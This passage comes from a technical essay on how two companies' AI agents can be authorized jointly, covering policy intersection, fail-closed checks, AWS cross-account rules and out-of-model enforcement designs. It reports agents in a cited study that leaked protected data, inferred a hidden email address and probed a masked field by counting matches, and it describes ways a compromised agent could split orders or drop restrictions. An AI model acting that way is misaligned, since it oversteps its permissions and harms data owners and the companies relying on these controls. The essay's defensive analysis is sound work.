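*Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) proposes a format for such descriptions and limits. An organisation signs a credential that states the agent, the organisation, the permitted operations and the limits on them. The four basic types of limit are a number with a unit, a time window, a list of allowed or forbidden values, and a text pattern such as the beginning of a file name. The software must refuse a request if the request lacks a field that a limit refers to, or if the credential contains a type of limit that the software does not recognise.

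Madhira works through a hypothetical case in which an insurer's agent negotiates with a repair shop. The agent's credential permits it only to settle two types of car claim, on one day, for between $500 and $5,000. The repair shop's software verifies the credential and checks each limit, then allows a settlement of $3,200 and refuses one of $7,500. The software also applies the shop's own rule that every request must include a workflow number. The example shows that the format can express such limits, but not that companies would find it easy to adopt.

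Purpose is harder to check than an amount. AGNTCY points out that the objective a person gives an agent is free-form prose, so a resource server cannot test a call against it. An agreed list of purposes partly solves this, because software can check a purpose code against the list. But the software still cannot tell whether the manufacturer will use the parts in production. A supplier that cares about this needs a contractual promise and perhaps an audit.

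Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol many agents use to send each other messages and tasks, also has no field for naming the operation. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and its messages contain identifiers, the sender's role, content and optional metadata. Agents publish lists of their skills, but a request does not have to say which skill it calls on, so the receiving agent infers this from the content. By contrast, a request under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to use tools, includes the tool's name.

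This creates a problem for any check that should stay outside the language model. Suppose the manufacturer's agent writes, "Can you get us 300 of part 4471 by Thursday?" The supplier's policy software may apply lenient rules if the supplier's model classifies this as a request for a quote, but stricter rules if the model classifies it as an order. Even if the software is deterministic, the rules it applies depend on the model's classification.

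AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension in which the sender puts the intended skill, actions and resources into the message's metadata. Nobody has registered this extension yet. Two companies could agree on a similar format, or the supplier could offer ordering as a named tool through MCP, which is simpler if the supplier has only a few operations.

### Why a declaration may narrow authority but never widen it

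The caller declares the operation and may be mistaken, compromised or dishonest. The supplier can safely use the declaration to restrict what the agent may do, but must not treat it as proof of permission.

Let A be the set of actions that the supplier already permits the manufacturer's agent to request, and D the set that the agent declares. The supplier should allow only the actions in both sets:

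E = A ∩ D

E can never contain anything outside A. If the supplier accepts orders up to €15,000 and the agent declares an order of up to €9,000, the limit for this request falls to €9,000. If the agent declares €50,000, the limit stays at €15,000. If the supplier used the union A ∪ D instead, the agent could raise its own limit by declaring a larger number.

The manufacturer has a good reason to declare less than its agent's full authority. If the agent declares only a stock query, the supplier's software can refuse to create an order even if the supplier's model misreads the message as an order. For this to work, the supplier must compare the declaration with what its own agent does. If the work goes beyond the declaration, the supplier should reject the message or pause the task to ask for authorization, which A2A 1.0 allows.

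Under AGNTCY's proposal, an agent that does not support the extension ignores the declaration. This keeps older agents working, but the manufacturer could believe it had restricted a request when it had not. If the manufacturer depends on the restriction, its software should send the message only after confirming that the supplier's agent supports the extension.

A signed credential from the manufacturer is stronger evidence than its agent's declaration, because the agent cannot alter the credential. It can show that the manufacturer permits its agent to spend €20,000, but it cannot raise the supplier's €15,000 limit, since the manufacturer has no authority over the supplier's sales. Madhira applies the same principle when one agent passes work to another. The second agent's credential must keep or tighten every limit in the first agent's credential.

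### When the same word means different things

Even a complete description fails if the companies define its words differently. TechRadar's *Why AI agents misread data across company boundaries*, an opinion piece by the head of the integration company Exalate, gives the example of an agent that connects the ticket systems Jira and ServiceNow. The agent treats "Priority" as meaning the same in both, so an urgent incident misses its deadline while the agent reports that someone is dealing with it.

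Suppose a customer uses "Priority 1" to mean a complete outage that needs a response within an hour, but its service provider uses it to mean only first place in the day's queue. The customer's policy lets its agent open Priority 1 tickets, and the provider's policy lets its agent accept them. Both checks pass and both companies' records show the same words, even though the provider has never agreed to respond within an hour.

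The parts order could go wrong in the same way. If the manufacturer counts calendar days and the supplier counts working days, both can approve "delivery within 5 days". For an order accepted on a Thursday, the manufacturer expects the parts by Tuesday, while the supplier may deliver them the following Thursday.

Using different words for the same thing is less dangerous than using the same word for different things. If one company calls a ticket "Pending" and the other calls it "Waiting on external", a strict check will refuse the action. That is inconvenient, but someone will notice and can add a translation. If both companies use the same word but mean different things by it, the check passes and nobody has a reason to look for a problem.

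Madhira suggests a small shared vocabulary for basic terms such as amounts and times, with a separate vocabulary for each industry. Each industry vocabulary has a version number, so both companies can confirm that they are using the same definitions. Companies can also test their definitions with sample cases, for example by checking whether both systems calculate the same latest delivery date for an order accepted on a Thursday. They need to repeat these tests because a company can change how it uses a field without telling its partner. TechRadar describes a case where a support team removes a drop-down list from its system, and the other company stops receiving the data but gets no error message.

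### Preconditions of a joint action

Two companies can agree on every term of an order that the supplier cannot deliver. Research on automated planning, in which software works out what actions will achieve a goal, can help define when a joint action can take place. *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* (Boutilier and Brafman, 2001) studies actions whose results depend on what other agents do at the same time. In one of its examples, two agents carry a table covered with blocks, and the blocks fall off if only one agent lifts.

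They describe an individual action by its preconditions, its effects and its concurrency conditions, which list the actions that must or must not happen alongside it. A joint action a = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ consists of one individual action for each agent. It is consistent if it passes three tests:

1. The preconditions of all the individual actions, taken together, contain no contradiction.
2. Their effects, taken together, contain no contradiction.
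3. Every individual action's concurrency conditions hold within a.

The agents can carry out a consistent joint action in a state s (a particular situation in the world) if every precondition of every individual action is true in s. The new state includes the effects of all the individual actions.

For order o, the two individual actions might be:

| | Manufacturer: place(o) | Supplier: accept(o) |
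|---|---|---|
| Precondition | BudgetSetAside(o) | StockReserved(o) |
| Effect | PaymentOwed(o) | DeliveryOwed(o) |
| Must happen together with | accept(o) | place(o) |

This pair is consistent. The companies can complete the order only when the manufacturer has set aside the money and the supplier has reserved the stock. The concurrency conditions prevent a half-finished order in which the manufacturer owes the payment but the supplier does not owe the parts.

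Other terms would make the order inconsistent. If the supplier accepts only orders the customer has already paid for, and the manufacturer places only orders it has not yet paid for, no state satisfies both preconditions. Waiting will not help, so one company has to change its terms. The effects can also conflict, for example if the manufacturer's system records the manufacturer as the owner of the parts as soon as the supplier accepts, while the supplier's system records the supplier as the owner until payment.

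In simple cases, the companies can test for such contradictions once, when they connect their systems. Boutilier and Brafman note, however, that when effects depend on circumstances, a joint action may be consistent in one state and inconsistent in another. If the supplier keeps ownership until payment only when the customer is new, the conflict over ownership arises only for new customers' orders. The companies then have to test consistency for each order. They have to check the preconditions for each order anyway, because stock and budgets change.

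The definition assumes a central controller that knows the whole state and can synchronise the agents. The manufacturer and the supplier have no such controller. Each knows its own facts and has to rely on the other's statements about the rest, so a signed statement that the stock is reserved is only as reliable as the supplier's records.

The planning model also treats any fact missing from the state as false. This is safe for StockReserved(o), because missing information leads to a refusal, but dangerous for a negative precondition such as "the parts are not under recall". If the supplier's recall records were unavailable, the model would treat the parts as not recalled and allow the order. The manufacturer should instead require confirmation that the supplier has checked for recalls and found none. The same caution applies to fields that an agent may not see. TechRadar gives the example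 of an agent that gets no answer when it looks up an "Escalation Owner" and concludes that the field does not exist.

### Permission and precondition in the parts order

Boutilier and Brafman's definition says nothing about permission. Their agents work for one team, so any action that is possible is also allowed. For mutual authorization, the order may proceed in state s only if all of the following are true:

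Enabledₘ ∧ Enabledₛ ∧ Permitsₘ(o) ∧ Permitsₛ(o) ∧ Consistent(a, s) ∧ Preconditions(a, s)

The subscripts m and s stand for the manufacturer and the supplier, and ∧ means "and". The two Permits terms cover the companies' policies. The last two terms are the tests from planning.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders 300 parts worth €9,000 for delivery in four days. Both policies permit the order, but the supplier has only 200 of the parts, so it cannot reserve the stock. Having a sales manager at the supplier approve the order again would not help, because the warehouse would still be 100 parts short. If instead the supplier had plenty of stock but the order were worth €16,000, reserving the parts would not make the order acceptable, because it would exceed the supplier's €15,000 limit.

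Keeping permission separate from the preconditions makes clear who can fix a problem, although treating it as another precondition would give the same yes-or-no result. The policy's owner can change a permission, while the warehouse has to supply missing stock. The separation also makes clear that the software should check the policies for permission and the inventory system for the stock reservation, which must still be in place when the order takes effect.

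## Combining two policies into one decision

The manufacturer's policy and the supplier's policy each give an answer about the same order, and software has to turn the two answers into one decision. Mutual authorization uses policy intersection: the two companies may do together only what both policies permit. The full rule for order o in state s adds the agents' status and each company's preconditions (Pre), and assumes that the two halves of the order are consistent:

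Proceed(o, s) = Permitsₘ(o) ∧ Permitsₛ(o) ∧ Enabledₘ ∧ Enabledₛ ∧ Preₘ(o, s) ∧ Preₛ(o, s)

Any one of the six terms can stop the order, and the result does not depend on which one the software checks first.

In ADR 0008, Microsoft justifies intersection as the default by arguing that a tool's owner governs access to it, the organisation behind an agent governs what the agent may do, and neither should be able to override the other. If the manufacturer's policy permits the set of orders Pₘ and the supplier's policy permits the set Pₛ, the companies can agree only on orders in Pₘ ∩ Pₛ. Adding a restriction to either policy can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

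### The decision table

A policy check can have outcomes other than yes or no. The policy may have no rule for the order or may permit it only on certain terms, and sometimes the policy software does not respond.

| One company's answer | Decision if the other company permits the order | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Proceed | A failed precondition or a suspended agent |
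| Permit with conditions | Proceed only if the order meets the conditions | Different terms |
| Explicit deny | Refuse | The company removes or amends the rule |
| No applicable rule | Refuse | The company adds a rule that permits the order |
| No answer | Refuse | The policy software recovers and the agent asks again |

If both companies attach conditions, the order must meet both sets. It fails if either company denies it, has no rule for it or does not respond. As with the limits in Madhira's credentials, a condition the software does not recognise leads to a refusal.

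Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, calls a missing rule an implicit deny. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* explains that an explicit deny overrides any permission for the same request, whereas an implicit deny lasts only until somebody adds a permission. Between two companies, both lead to a refusal, because the manufacturer cannot add a missing permission to the supplier's policy. The distinction is still worth recording because the remedies differ. An explicit deny is probably deliberate, while a missing rule may only mean that nobody at the supplier thought of this kind of order.

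The argument for failing closed, or refusing an action when one policy check gives no answer, is that a missing answer doesn't show whether the policy would permit the action. If the manufacturer's software treats a timeout as a permit, the supplier's €15,000 limit works only while the supplier's policy software is running, and anyone who wants to get around the limit can try to overload that software. A wrong refusal is also easier to correct than a wrong acceptance, because the agent can resubmit a refused order, while an accepted one may already bind both companies. Microsoft's design also returns a denial after a timeout or a failed attempt to fetch a policy.

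Failing closed makes each company dependent on the other's systems. If each company's policy software is available 99.5% of the time and the failures are independent, both are available only about 99% of the time, and every joint order fails during the rest. This is tolerable for machine parts but harder to accept for a hospital ordering blood, where a refusal can do more harm than a mistaken order. The hospital and its supplier could agree on an emergency rule in advance and each keep a signed copy. During an outage, the software could then apply a rule that both sides had already approved.

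### Separating conflict from silence

Research on policy languages explains why software needs to be careful when a policy has no rule for a request. Bruns and Huth (2011) build a policy language in *Access Control via Belnap Logic* on a logic with four values: grant, deny, conflict (the policy contains grounds both to grant and to deny) and gap (no rule applies). They offer several operators for combining two policies, including ∧, which checks for agreement, and ⊕, which pools the information from both.

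| Manufacturer | Supplier | Result with ∧ | Result with ⊕ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| Grant | Deny | Deny | Conflict |
| Grant | Gap | Gap | Grant |
| Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |

Pooling makes sense when one company has split its own policy into several modules, because a module about travel expenses has no rules for parts orders. It is wrong for mutual authorization, because a grant from the manufacturer would be enough when the supplier has no rule. The agreement operator avoids this mistake but still leaves a gap, and a gateway must allow or block the order. Bruns and Huth define a wrapper, written p↓, that turns every gap or conflict into a deny. A designer can combine the policies with ∧ and apply the wrapper at the end, which preserves the reason for a refusal until the last step.

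Their "conflict" means contradictory answers to one request, which is narrower than the policy conflicts that arise between companies. In the parts order, the conflict covers a range of possible requests, where each company would accept some terms but no terms suit both. The four values do not include an outage either, so a designer has to add "no answer" separately. Other formal systems make that possible. For example, *D-algebra for composing access control policy decisions* presents an algebra that can express any decision table as a formula, which software can compute efficiently.

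### The AWS rule for requests between accounts

AWS applies policy intersection in a widely used commercial product. Its customers keep their data and software in accounts, each with its own policies. When a user or program in one account requests a resource in another, AWS evaluates the request under each account's policies and allows it only if both evaluations return "Allow".

AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* works through an example. Carlos, a developer, uses a role called Demo in one account. A role is an identity with its own permissions that people or programs can take on. Carlos wants to save a file in a bucket, or storage container, that belongs to another account. Two policies matter:

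| | Policy on Carlos's role | Policy on the production bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Allows | Listing all buckets; any operation on files in the production bucket | The Demo role may read, save, replicate and restore files |
| Denies | Any operation on a bucket with "log" in its name | Nothing |

Carlos first tries to save the file in the production logs bucket by mistake. His own account's policy explicitly denies this, so AWS refuses the request. The logs bucket also has no policy that grants him access. He then tries the production bucket, and the request succeeds because his account's policy and the bucket's policy both allow him to save files there.

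Carlos's policy permits any operation on files in the production bucket, but the bucket's policy does not mention deletion, so AWS refuses to let him delete a file. AWS would allow the deletion if the same two policies belonged to one account.

| Request | Two accounts | One account |
|---|---|---|
| Save in the logs bucket | Refuse | Refuse |
| Save in the production bucket | Allow | Allow |
| Delete from the production bucket | Refuse | Allow |

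AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that, within one account, AWS takes the union of the permissions on the user and the resource, so one permission is enough unless a policy explicitly denies the request. This is reasonable because the same owner controls both policies, and a permission in either one expresses that owner's consent. With two owners, one owner's permission doesn't establish the other's consent. Even within one account, AWS takes the intersection when a policy sets the maximum permissions a user can have, as a permissions boundary does.

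*A Modular Approach to Composing Access Control Policies* (Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati, 2000) treats a policy as a set of triples, each naming a subject, an object and an action, and defines an algebra for combining these sets. Addition, P₁ + P₂, is the union of two policies. It suits the main gate of a site with several divisions, where each division knows which visitors it expects and any of them can let a visitor in. Conjunction, P₁ & P₂, is the intersection. It suits patients' records that several divisions share, if every authority over a record must agree before anyone opens it.

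The algebra also accepts a policy as a black box, which the software can query about a particular request without knowing the policy's rules. This is useful between companies because the supplier may be willing to answer questions about individual orders but not to publish its policy. AWS does not have this problem because it holds both accounts' policies and evaluates both itself. The manufacturer and the supplier have no common operator, so they also have to decide where to compute the intersection.

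### Two ways to lose half of the check

AWS also lets users in one account reach another account's resources through a role in the second account. AWS's *Cross account resource access in IAM* (2025) gives the example of a software partner that needs access to a customer's storage. The customer creates a role with the necessary permissions and names the partner's account as one that may use it. When the partner's software takes on the role, it temporarily gives up its original permissions and receives the role's permissions.

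From then on, the role's permissions apply. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* specifies that AWS does not evaluate the caller's original policies for these later requests. Suppose the owner of the logs bucket creates a role that can save files there, and Carlos's account allows him to assume it. Carlos can then save the file even though his own policy still forbids him to access log buckets. Both accounts have authorized him to use the role, but only the bucket owner's account checks each action.

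A supplier can create the same gap by giving the manufacturer's agent a customer login, if the ordering system checks only the login's permissions. AWS offers a partial remedy called a session policy, which the caller can attach when it takes on a role. The session then has only the permissions that both the role's policy and the session policy allow, so the caller can add its own restrictions. Because a session policy is optional, a compromised agent could leave it out. A manufacturer that relies on one should therefore have its gateway obtain the credentials and attach the policy.

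A very broad permission can also make one side's check meaningless. AWS warns that a user with full access to all resources in all accounts automatically gains access to anything that another account later shares with the user's account. Similarly, if the manufacturer permitted its agent to place "any order the supplier accepts", the software would still evaluate two policies, but the supplier's policy alone would decide the result. A reviewer can therefore check whether there are requests that each side would refuse on its own.

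### The real ceiling in the parts order

In the parts order, with v for the value in euros and d for the delivery time in days, the two companies' limits are:

Pₘ: v ≤ 20,000 and d ≤ 5

Pₛ: v ≤ 15,000 and (v ≤ 10,000 or d ≥ 7)

The lower of the two spending limits suggests that the agents can agree on orders up to €15,000. But above €10,000, the supplier needs at least seven days and the manufacturer accepts at most five. No number of days satisfies both conditions, so the real ceiling is €10,000:

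Pₘ ∩ Pₛ: v ≤ 10,000 and d ≤ 5

Four orders with delivery in four days show the different outcomes:

| Value | Manufacturer's policy | Supplier's policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €9,000 | Permit | Permit | Proceed if the agents are enabled and the preconditions hold |
| €12,000 | Permit | Refuse, because delivery is too soon | Refuse |
| €18,000 | Permit | Refuse, because the value is above €15,000 | Refuse |
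| €25,000 | Refuse, because the value is above €20,000 | Refuse, because the value is above €15,000 | Refuse |

The €12,000 order is a policy conflict. The supplier would accept it with delivery in seven days and the manufacturer would accept it with delivery in five, but neither would accept the other's terms. The €18,000 order fails because the supplier would refuse it at any delivery time. The €25,000 order exceeds both companies' spending limits, so a change by one company would not help.

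To combine policies safely, software should evaluate the complete order against each policy and then combine the two answers, rather than merge the policies one field at a time. In this example, a program that took the lower spending limit and the shorter delivery limit would arrive at €15,000 and five days. It would then allow the €12,000 order, which the supplier's policy forbids, because the merged limits omit the link between the supplier's delivery rule and the order's value. A company that wants to know the ceiling in advance has to search for combinations of terms that pass both policies, which is easy with two numbers but harder with many interacting rules.

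### Designs in which the resource owner sets the maximum

In a symmetric intersection, both policies have the same status. Some designs instead start with the resource owner's policy and allow the other side's policy only to narrow it. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe one such design, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. Their employer, Redpanda Data, has a fuller version in production.

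OBPE places software between an agent and the systems it uses. For each call, the software does the following:

1. It identifies the agent from information that the agent cannot alter.
2. It treats the call as denied unless the data owner's policy permits it.
3. It applies the agent's own policy, which may leave the owner's decision unchanged or tighten it to "defer" or "deny". A deferred call waits for a decision from outside the agent and expires as a denial if none arrives.
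4. If the call can go ahead, it narrows the request where the policies require this, for example by capping the number of records.
5. It removes or masks protected parts of the response before the agent sees them.

If T(S) is the set of exchanges possible under the owner's policy S, and T(S, A) is the set possible once the agent's policy A also applies, then:

T(S, A) ⊆ T(S)

Millstone and colleagues prove that the agent's policy cannot expand the permissions the owner grants and that the order of the rules does not change the combined policy. The proof depends on stated conditions, including that every call passes through the software. It also does not protect against an owner's policy that is too generous.

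The evaluation of OBPE used 71 tasks, four language models and simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. The main comparison was between agents whose prompts contained six data-handling rules and the same agents with OBPE added.

| Outcome | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change took effect | 57.6% | 0.2% |
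| A forbidden change took effect | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent fulfilled the task, whether or not policy permitted it | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent finished permitted work without a violation or leak | 22.0% | 58.9% |

When each group of related tasks counts equally, the gains are smaller but still large. On that measure, OBPE reduced the failures in the table's first row by 41 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28 to 55) and raised safe, useful work by 22 points (10 to 35). The figures on useful work are less certain than those on forbidden changes, because language models judged whether the agents had fulfilled their tasks, while the data on forbidden changes come from system records.

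These results are good evidence for enforcing policy outside the model, but they do not test an agreement between two companies. OBPE and mutual authorization permit the same orders when both policies are present. When the agent has no policy of its own, however, OBPE applies the owner's policy alone. If the supplier used OBPE and the manufacturer had not registered a policy, a €12,000 order with delivery in seven days would go through, even though the manufacturer's rules forbid it. A symmetric check would refuse the order because the manufacturer's policy is missing.

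OBPE's default is sensible for reading data, where only the data's owner has something to protect. A purchase involves two resources, the supplier's parts and the manufacturer's money, so each company has to set a maximum. A design with one owner is adequate only if it refuses every order that lacks the other company's policy.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, give both sides a maximum. Each agent carries a signed identity card that lists all the permissions it may ever use. The agent's developer declares a set of permissions, the organisation that runs the agent chooses a subset, and a registry that both sides trust signs the result. When agent A contacts agent B, their rights for the session are:

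Session = Policy_B ∩ (Max_A ∩ Max_B)

Max_A and Max_B are the permissions on the two cards, and Policy_B is an optional access policy for the agent that receives the request. Each stage can only narrow what the previous stage allows. If an administrator at the supplier accidentally set Policy_B to allow everything, the limits on both cards would still apply, which is an advantage over a check that depends on one editable policy.

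The formula fits the parts order less well. It includes no access policy for agent A, so the manufacturer would have to put its five-day delivery rule on the agent's identity card. Intersecting the two agents' general permissions can also remove a permission that the action needs. The supplier's agent must be able to change the stock database to accept an order, but the manufacturer's agent should not have that permission, so the session would not include it. Checking the same order against both policies avoids this, because each company can permit the order without giving its agent the other agent's powers.

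InterSAGE also requires all participants to trust the registry, although several organisations could run it together. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave performance tests and detailed proofs to later publications, so there is no evidence yet on how much useful work the design would block.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Requests that are acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable result. The manufacturer's agent could split the €12,000 order into two orders of €6,000, each for delivery in four days. Both would pass, although the supplier may need seven days to make all the parts. To prevent this, the supplier needs a rule limiting the total value of recent orders, and its software needs a reliable record of them. Millstone and colleagues include cumulative limits in their design, but the version they released and tested does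 not enforce them.

Their tests also produced leaks that no single decision would have caught. In four trials, an agent worked out a protected email address from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In another, an agent asked for records whose hidden email field contained certain text and used the number of matches to test its guesses.

Gong and Qian (1993), in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, analysed a related problem, in which permissions that are harmless separately combine to give forbidden access. In their example, a corporation buys a research organisation. At the research organisation, Alice may read Bob's files, but Bob may not read hers. At the corporation, Diana may read Charles's files. After the merger, the administrators let Charles read Alice's files and let Bob read Diana's. Bob can now reach Alice's files through Diana and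 Charles, which the research organisation never allowed.

They propose two principles for connecting systems. Under the principle of autonomy, anything a system permitted internally before the connection must remain possible afterwards. Under the principle of security, anything it forbade internally must remain forbidden, including by indirect routes. Mutual authorization is compatible with autonomy, because refusing a joint order does not limit what either company can do alone. But checking requests individually does not ensure security in this sense, because the manufacturer and the supplier could each approve every link in a chain like Bob's.

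Gong and Qian show that software can check a given set of links fairly easily. It traces every direct and indirect route and compares the result with what each system originally allowed, in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of users. Finding the largest secure set of links is much harder. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The proof holds even for a very simple kind of access list, so richer policies are unlikely to be easier.

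A practical compromise is to add links one at a time and reject any that would create a forbidden route. The result is always secure but may not be the most useful, because accepting one link early can rule out two better ones. The manufacturer and the supplier would check each order and also test for indirect routes whenever they share a new system or type of data.

### When intersection blocks useful work

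The main objection to intersection is that it can block transactions that both companies want. Both policies set spending limits well above €10,000, but no order between €10,000 and €15,000 can go through. The problem grows with the number of rules, because each company writes its rules without knowing how they interact with the other's. Microsoft acknowledges that denials caused by conflicting policies can be hard to understand, and that staff at the two organisations may have to contact each other to resolve them.

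The OBPE results give only a rough idea of the size of this drawback. The share of tasks that agents fulfilled was 18 percentage points lower with OBPE, partly because policy was supposed to stop or defer 12 of the 71 tasks. Agents fulfilled 72% of the 54 tasks that OBPE should have allowed in a narrower form, and 90% of the five that it should have allowed unchanged. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often such a check would obstruct ordinary work, and Millstone and colleagues don't try to estimate this.

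The aim should be to reduce unnecessary refusals while still requiring both companies to agree. Replacing intersection with union would remove that requirement. The manufacturer's agent could then commit the supplier to a €20,000 order with delivery in four days because the manufacturer's own policy permits it, and few suppliers would accept that.

For requests to read data, the software can often return the permitted part. OBPE does this by removing protected fields, which lets the agent finish work that a complete refusal would have blocked. The method is less suitable for commitments. If the software cut the €12,000 order to €10,000, the manufacturer might not have enough parts to run its production line. The smaller order would also be a new proposal, so both companies would have to check it.

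If the same conflict keeps occurring, one of the companies should change its policy. The supplier might offer faster delivery on large orders for a surcharge, or the manufacturer might accept seven days for parts it does not need urgently. The new rule would then apply to every order without anyone intervening.

A negotiated exception is the better answer when the conflict is rare, the order is valuable enough to justify a person's time, and the rule in the way is one that the company is free to relax. Let Xₘ and Xₛ be the sets of individual orders for which authorised people at the manufacturer and the supplier have approved an exception. The permitted orders become:

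(Pₘ ∪ Xₘ) ∩ (Pₛ ∪ Xₛ)

Suppose a purchasing manager at the manufacturer agrees to wait seven days for one €12,000 order. That order enters Xₘ, and the supplier's policy already permits it, so it can go ahead without an exception from the supplier. If the supplier had instead agreed to deliver in five days, only the supplier would have needed to make an exception. In both cases, the company whose rule is relaxed approves the exception, and the intersection ensures that the order still complies with the other company's policy.

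Bonatti and colleagues handle exceptions of this kind with an operator that replaces part of a policy. In their example, a library borrower with an overdue book cannot take out that book again unless the responsible librarian vouches for the loan. The exception affects only the blocked loans. An exception for a parts order should be equally narrow. It should name the order, its exact terms, the person who approved the exception and when the exception expires. The agent must not be able to approve the exception.

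Some refusals should not allow exceptions. For example, a sales manager cannot waive an export ban, and the manufacturer's approval cannot replace an answer that the supplier's software failed to give. Exceptions lose their value if people grant them automatically. Millstone and colleagues warn that tired approvers can start accepting requests without properly reviewing them, and recommend revisiting the policy when approval requests increase.

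## Choosing where the check runs and how much policy each side discloses

To find out whether an order is in Pₘ ∩ Pₛ, somebody's software has to evaluate both policies, but the companies may not want to show them to each other. A supplier that knows the manufacturer's agent can spend €20,000 has less reason to offer a discount. A manufacturer that knows the supplier needs seven days for orders above €10,000 can guess how much spare capacity the supplier has.

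A designer therefore has to choose what each company reveals and whose software each company relies on to decide the order. The main options are private enforcement by each company, signed limits sent with the request, a full exchange of policies, a justification built from signed statements, and a single agreement that both companies sign.

### Each company enforces its own policy

Under private enforcement, each company checks the order on its own computers and reveals only the answer. *Semantic Policy Enforcement and Reconciliation for Information Exchange in XMPP* (Ulicny, Ng and colleagues, 2011) demonstrated this with instant messaging. XMPP, the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol, is an open standard under which each organisation runs its own chat server and cannot impose rules on anyone else's. The researchers gave each of two servers a plugin that intercepted every message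 and tested it against that server's policy.

Two chat servers each used simple, arbitrary rules about who could appear online, which people must do before they can chat. Server 1 allowed men on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and women on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. Server 2 allowed addresses beginning with A to L from Monday to Wednesday, and M to Z from Thursday to Saturday. Amy on Server 1 could therefore chat with Brenda on Server 2 only on Tuesdays. The servers enforced the intersection of the two policies, though neither computed it or had access to the other's rules.

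The parts order could work in the same way. The supplier's software checks the request and returns a signed offer with the final price and delivery date. The manufacturer's software checks that offer and signs an acceptance, and the order becomes binding only when both signatures cover identical terms. The manufacturer doesn't have to disclose its €20,000 limit, although the supplier could infer it from a long series of refusals. The manufacturer's own software also applies the five-day rule, so it doesn't have to trust the supplier to do so.

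The main drawback is that the agents have to find acceptable terms by trial and error. If the manufacturer's agent asks for €12,000 of parts in four days, the supplier's agent may offer seven days, and the manufacturer's software will refuse. Neither agent can tell that no delivery time would work, so they may keep trying until they reach the limit on attempts. Private enforcement also covers only what each company can observe. If the supplier promises to keep the engineer's phone number on servers in the EU, the manufacturer's software can check that the offer contains the promise but not that the supplier keeps it.

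### The requester sends signed limits

The agents could find acceptable terms faster if the supplier knew some of the manufacturer's limits. In Microsoft's ADR 0008, the agent attaches a signed list of its organisation's constraints to the request. The organisation performing the action evaluates its own policy and these claims, then computes the intersection. Microsoft puts the calculation there so that the tool's owner does not have to show its policy to outsiders.

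The claims have five fields:

| Field | What it contains | Possible value for the parts order |
|---|---|---|
| permitted_purposes | The purposes the agent may act for | Production stock |
| data_residency | The countries where the data may be, if the organisation restricts this | Germany, Netherlands |
| max_trust_tier | The highest trust level at which the agent may operate | The level for suppliers under contract |
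| exp | The expiry time, which matches that of the agent's identity token | 14:15 UTC |
| iss | The organisation that issued the claims, identified by its web domain | The manufacturer |

None of these fields can hold a price or a delivery date, so the supplier's software could apply every claim correctly and still break the manufacturer's five-day rule. The two companies would have to add fields for them, perhaps using Madhira's format for limits. They should also add the agent's identifier and the order number. Without them, an agent could attach claims that the manufacturer issued for a different task.

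The manufacturer can keep most of its policy private by signing limits for one order at a time. A signed limit of "at most €9,000, within five days" gives the supplier what it needs to know about this order without revealing the €20,000 limit.

However, the manufacturer's signature proves only what the manufacturer asked for, not that the supplier's software checked the claims. A bug could make the software skip them, and a supplier that wants the sale has little incentive to look for such a bug. Microsoft also makes the claims optional, so the supplier has to decide whether to refuse a request that arrives without them, as a check that fails closed would.

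The manufacturer can reduce its dependence on the supplier by checking the request before sending it. Microsoft supports this for rules about purpose and country. At a fixed web address, the supplier publishes a small file that lists the purposes it supports and the countries where it processes data. If the file lists a country that the manufacturer forbids, the manufacturer's software can stop the request before any data leaves. The manufacturer still relies on the supplier to describe itself accurately.

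When the supplier adds terms later, such as the delivery date, the manufacturer still needs to approve the final offer, as it does under private enforcement. If it keeps this final check, the signed limits help the supplier make an acceptable first offer, and a mistake by the supplier leads only to another round of messages. Without the check, the manufacturer's only protection is the signed limits, which the supplier enforces.

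### The companies exchange full policies

Two companies that show each other their full policies can work out in advance which orders will pass. In the parts example, either company could calculate the €10,000 ceiling before its agent sent a request.

Ulicny and colleagues tested a full exchange on the same chat servers. This time, a user on Server 1 wanted to join a chatroom on Server 2, and both servers had rules about who could join. VIStology's *Two Policies, One Exchange*, a web page from the company that carried out most of the research, sets out the steps:

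1. The user asks Server 1 for access to the chatroom.
2. Server 1 requests the chatroom's policy from Server 2.
3. Server 2 sends back the policy.
4. Server 1 computes a reconciled policy, meaning one that satisfies both originals.
5. If it succeeds, it sends the reconciled policy to Server 2.
6. Both servers apply the reconciled policy to the user's request.

Since both servers enforce the result, neither depends entirely on the other's software. But the researchers tested the protocol on a very easy case. Server 1 let only men join chatrooms and Server 2 let anyone join, so the reconciled policy was the same as Server 1's. The parts order is harder because neither company's policy is stricter than the other's on every point.

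The paper gives no general method for computing a reconciled policy, as VIStology acknowledges. VIStology adds that only the conference talk described the operation as joining the two sets of conditions with "and". The paper also doesn't define when two policies are irreconcilable, which matters because joining conditions with "and" always produces a policy, even if no request can satisfy it. If the supplier needed seven days for every order, the combined policy would require delivery in at most five days and at least seven. Software enforcing it would safely refuse every order, but the companies might take weeks to realise that their agents could never do business. A designer should therefore have the software search for an acceptable order and alert staff if there is none.

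#### Matching the two vocabularies

The researchers also tried to reconcile policies that used different vocabularies. Server 1 described its users in FOAF (Friend of a Friend), a vocabulary for people and their connections, and Server 2 used vCard, a format for electronic business cards. A matching program compared the terms and kept the eight pairs with confidence scores of at least 0.9 out of 1. The software turned these pairs into rules that let each server apply the other's terms to its own data.

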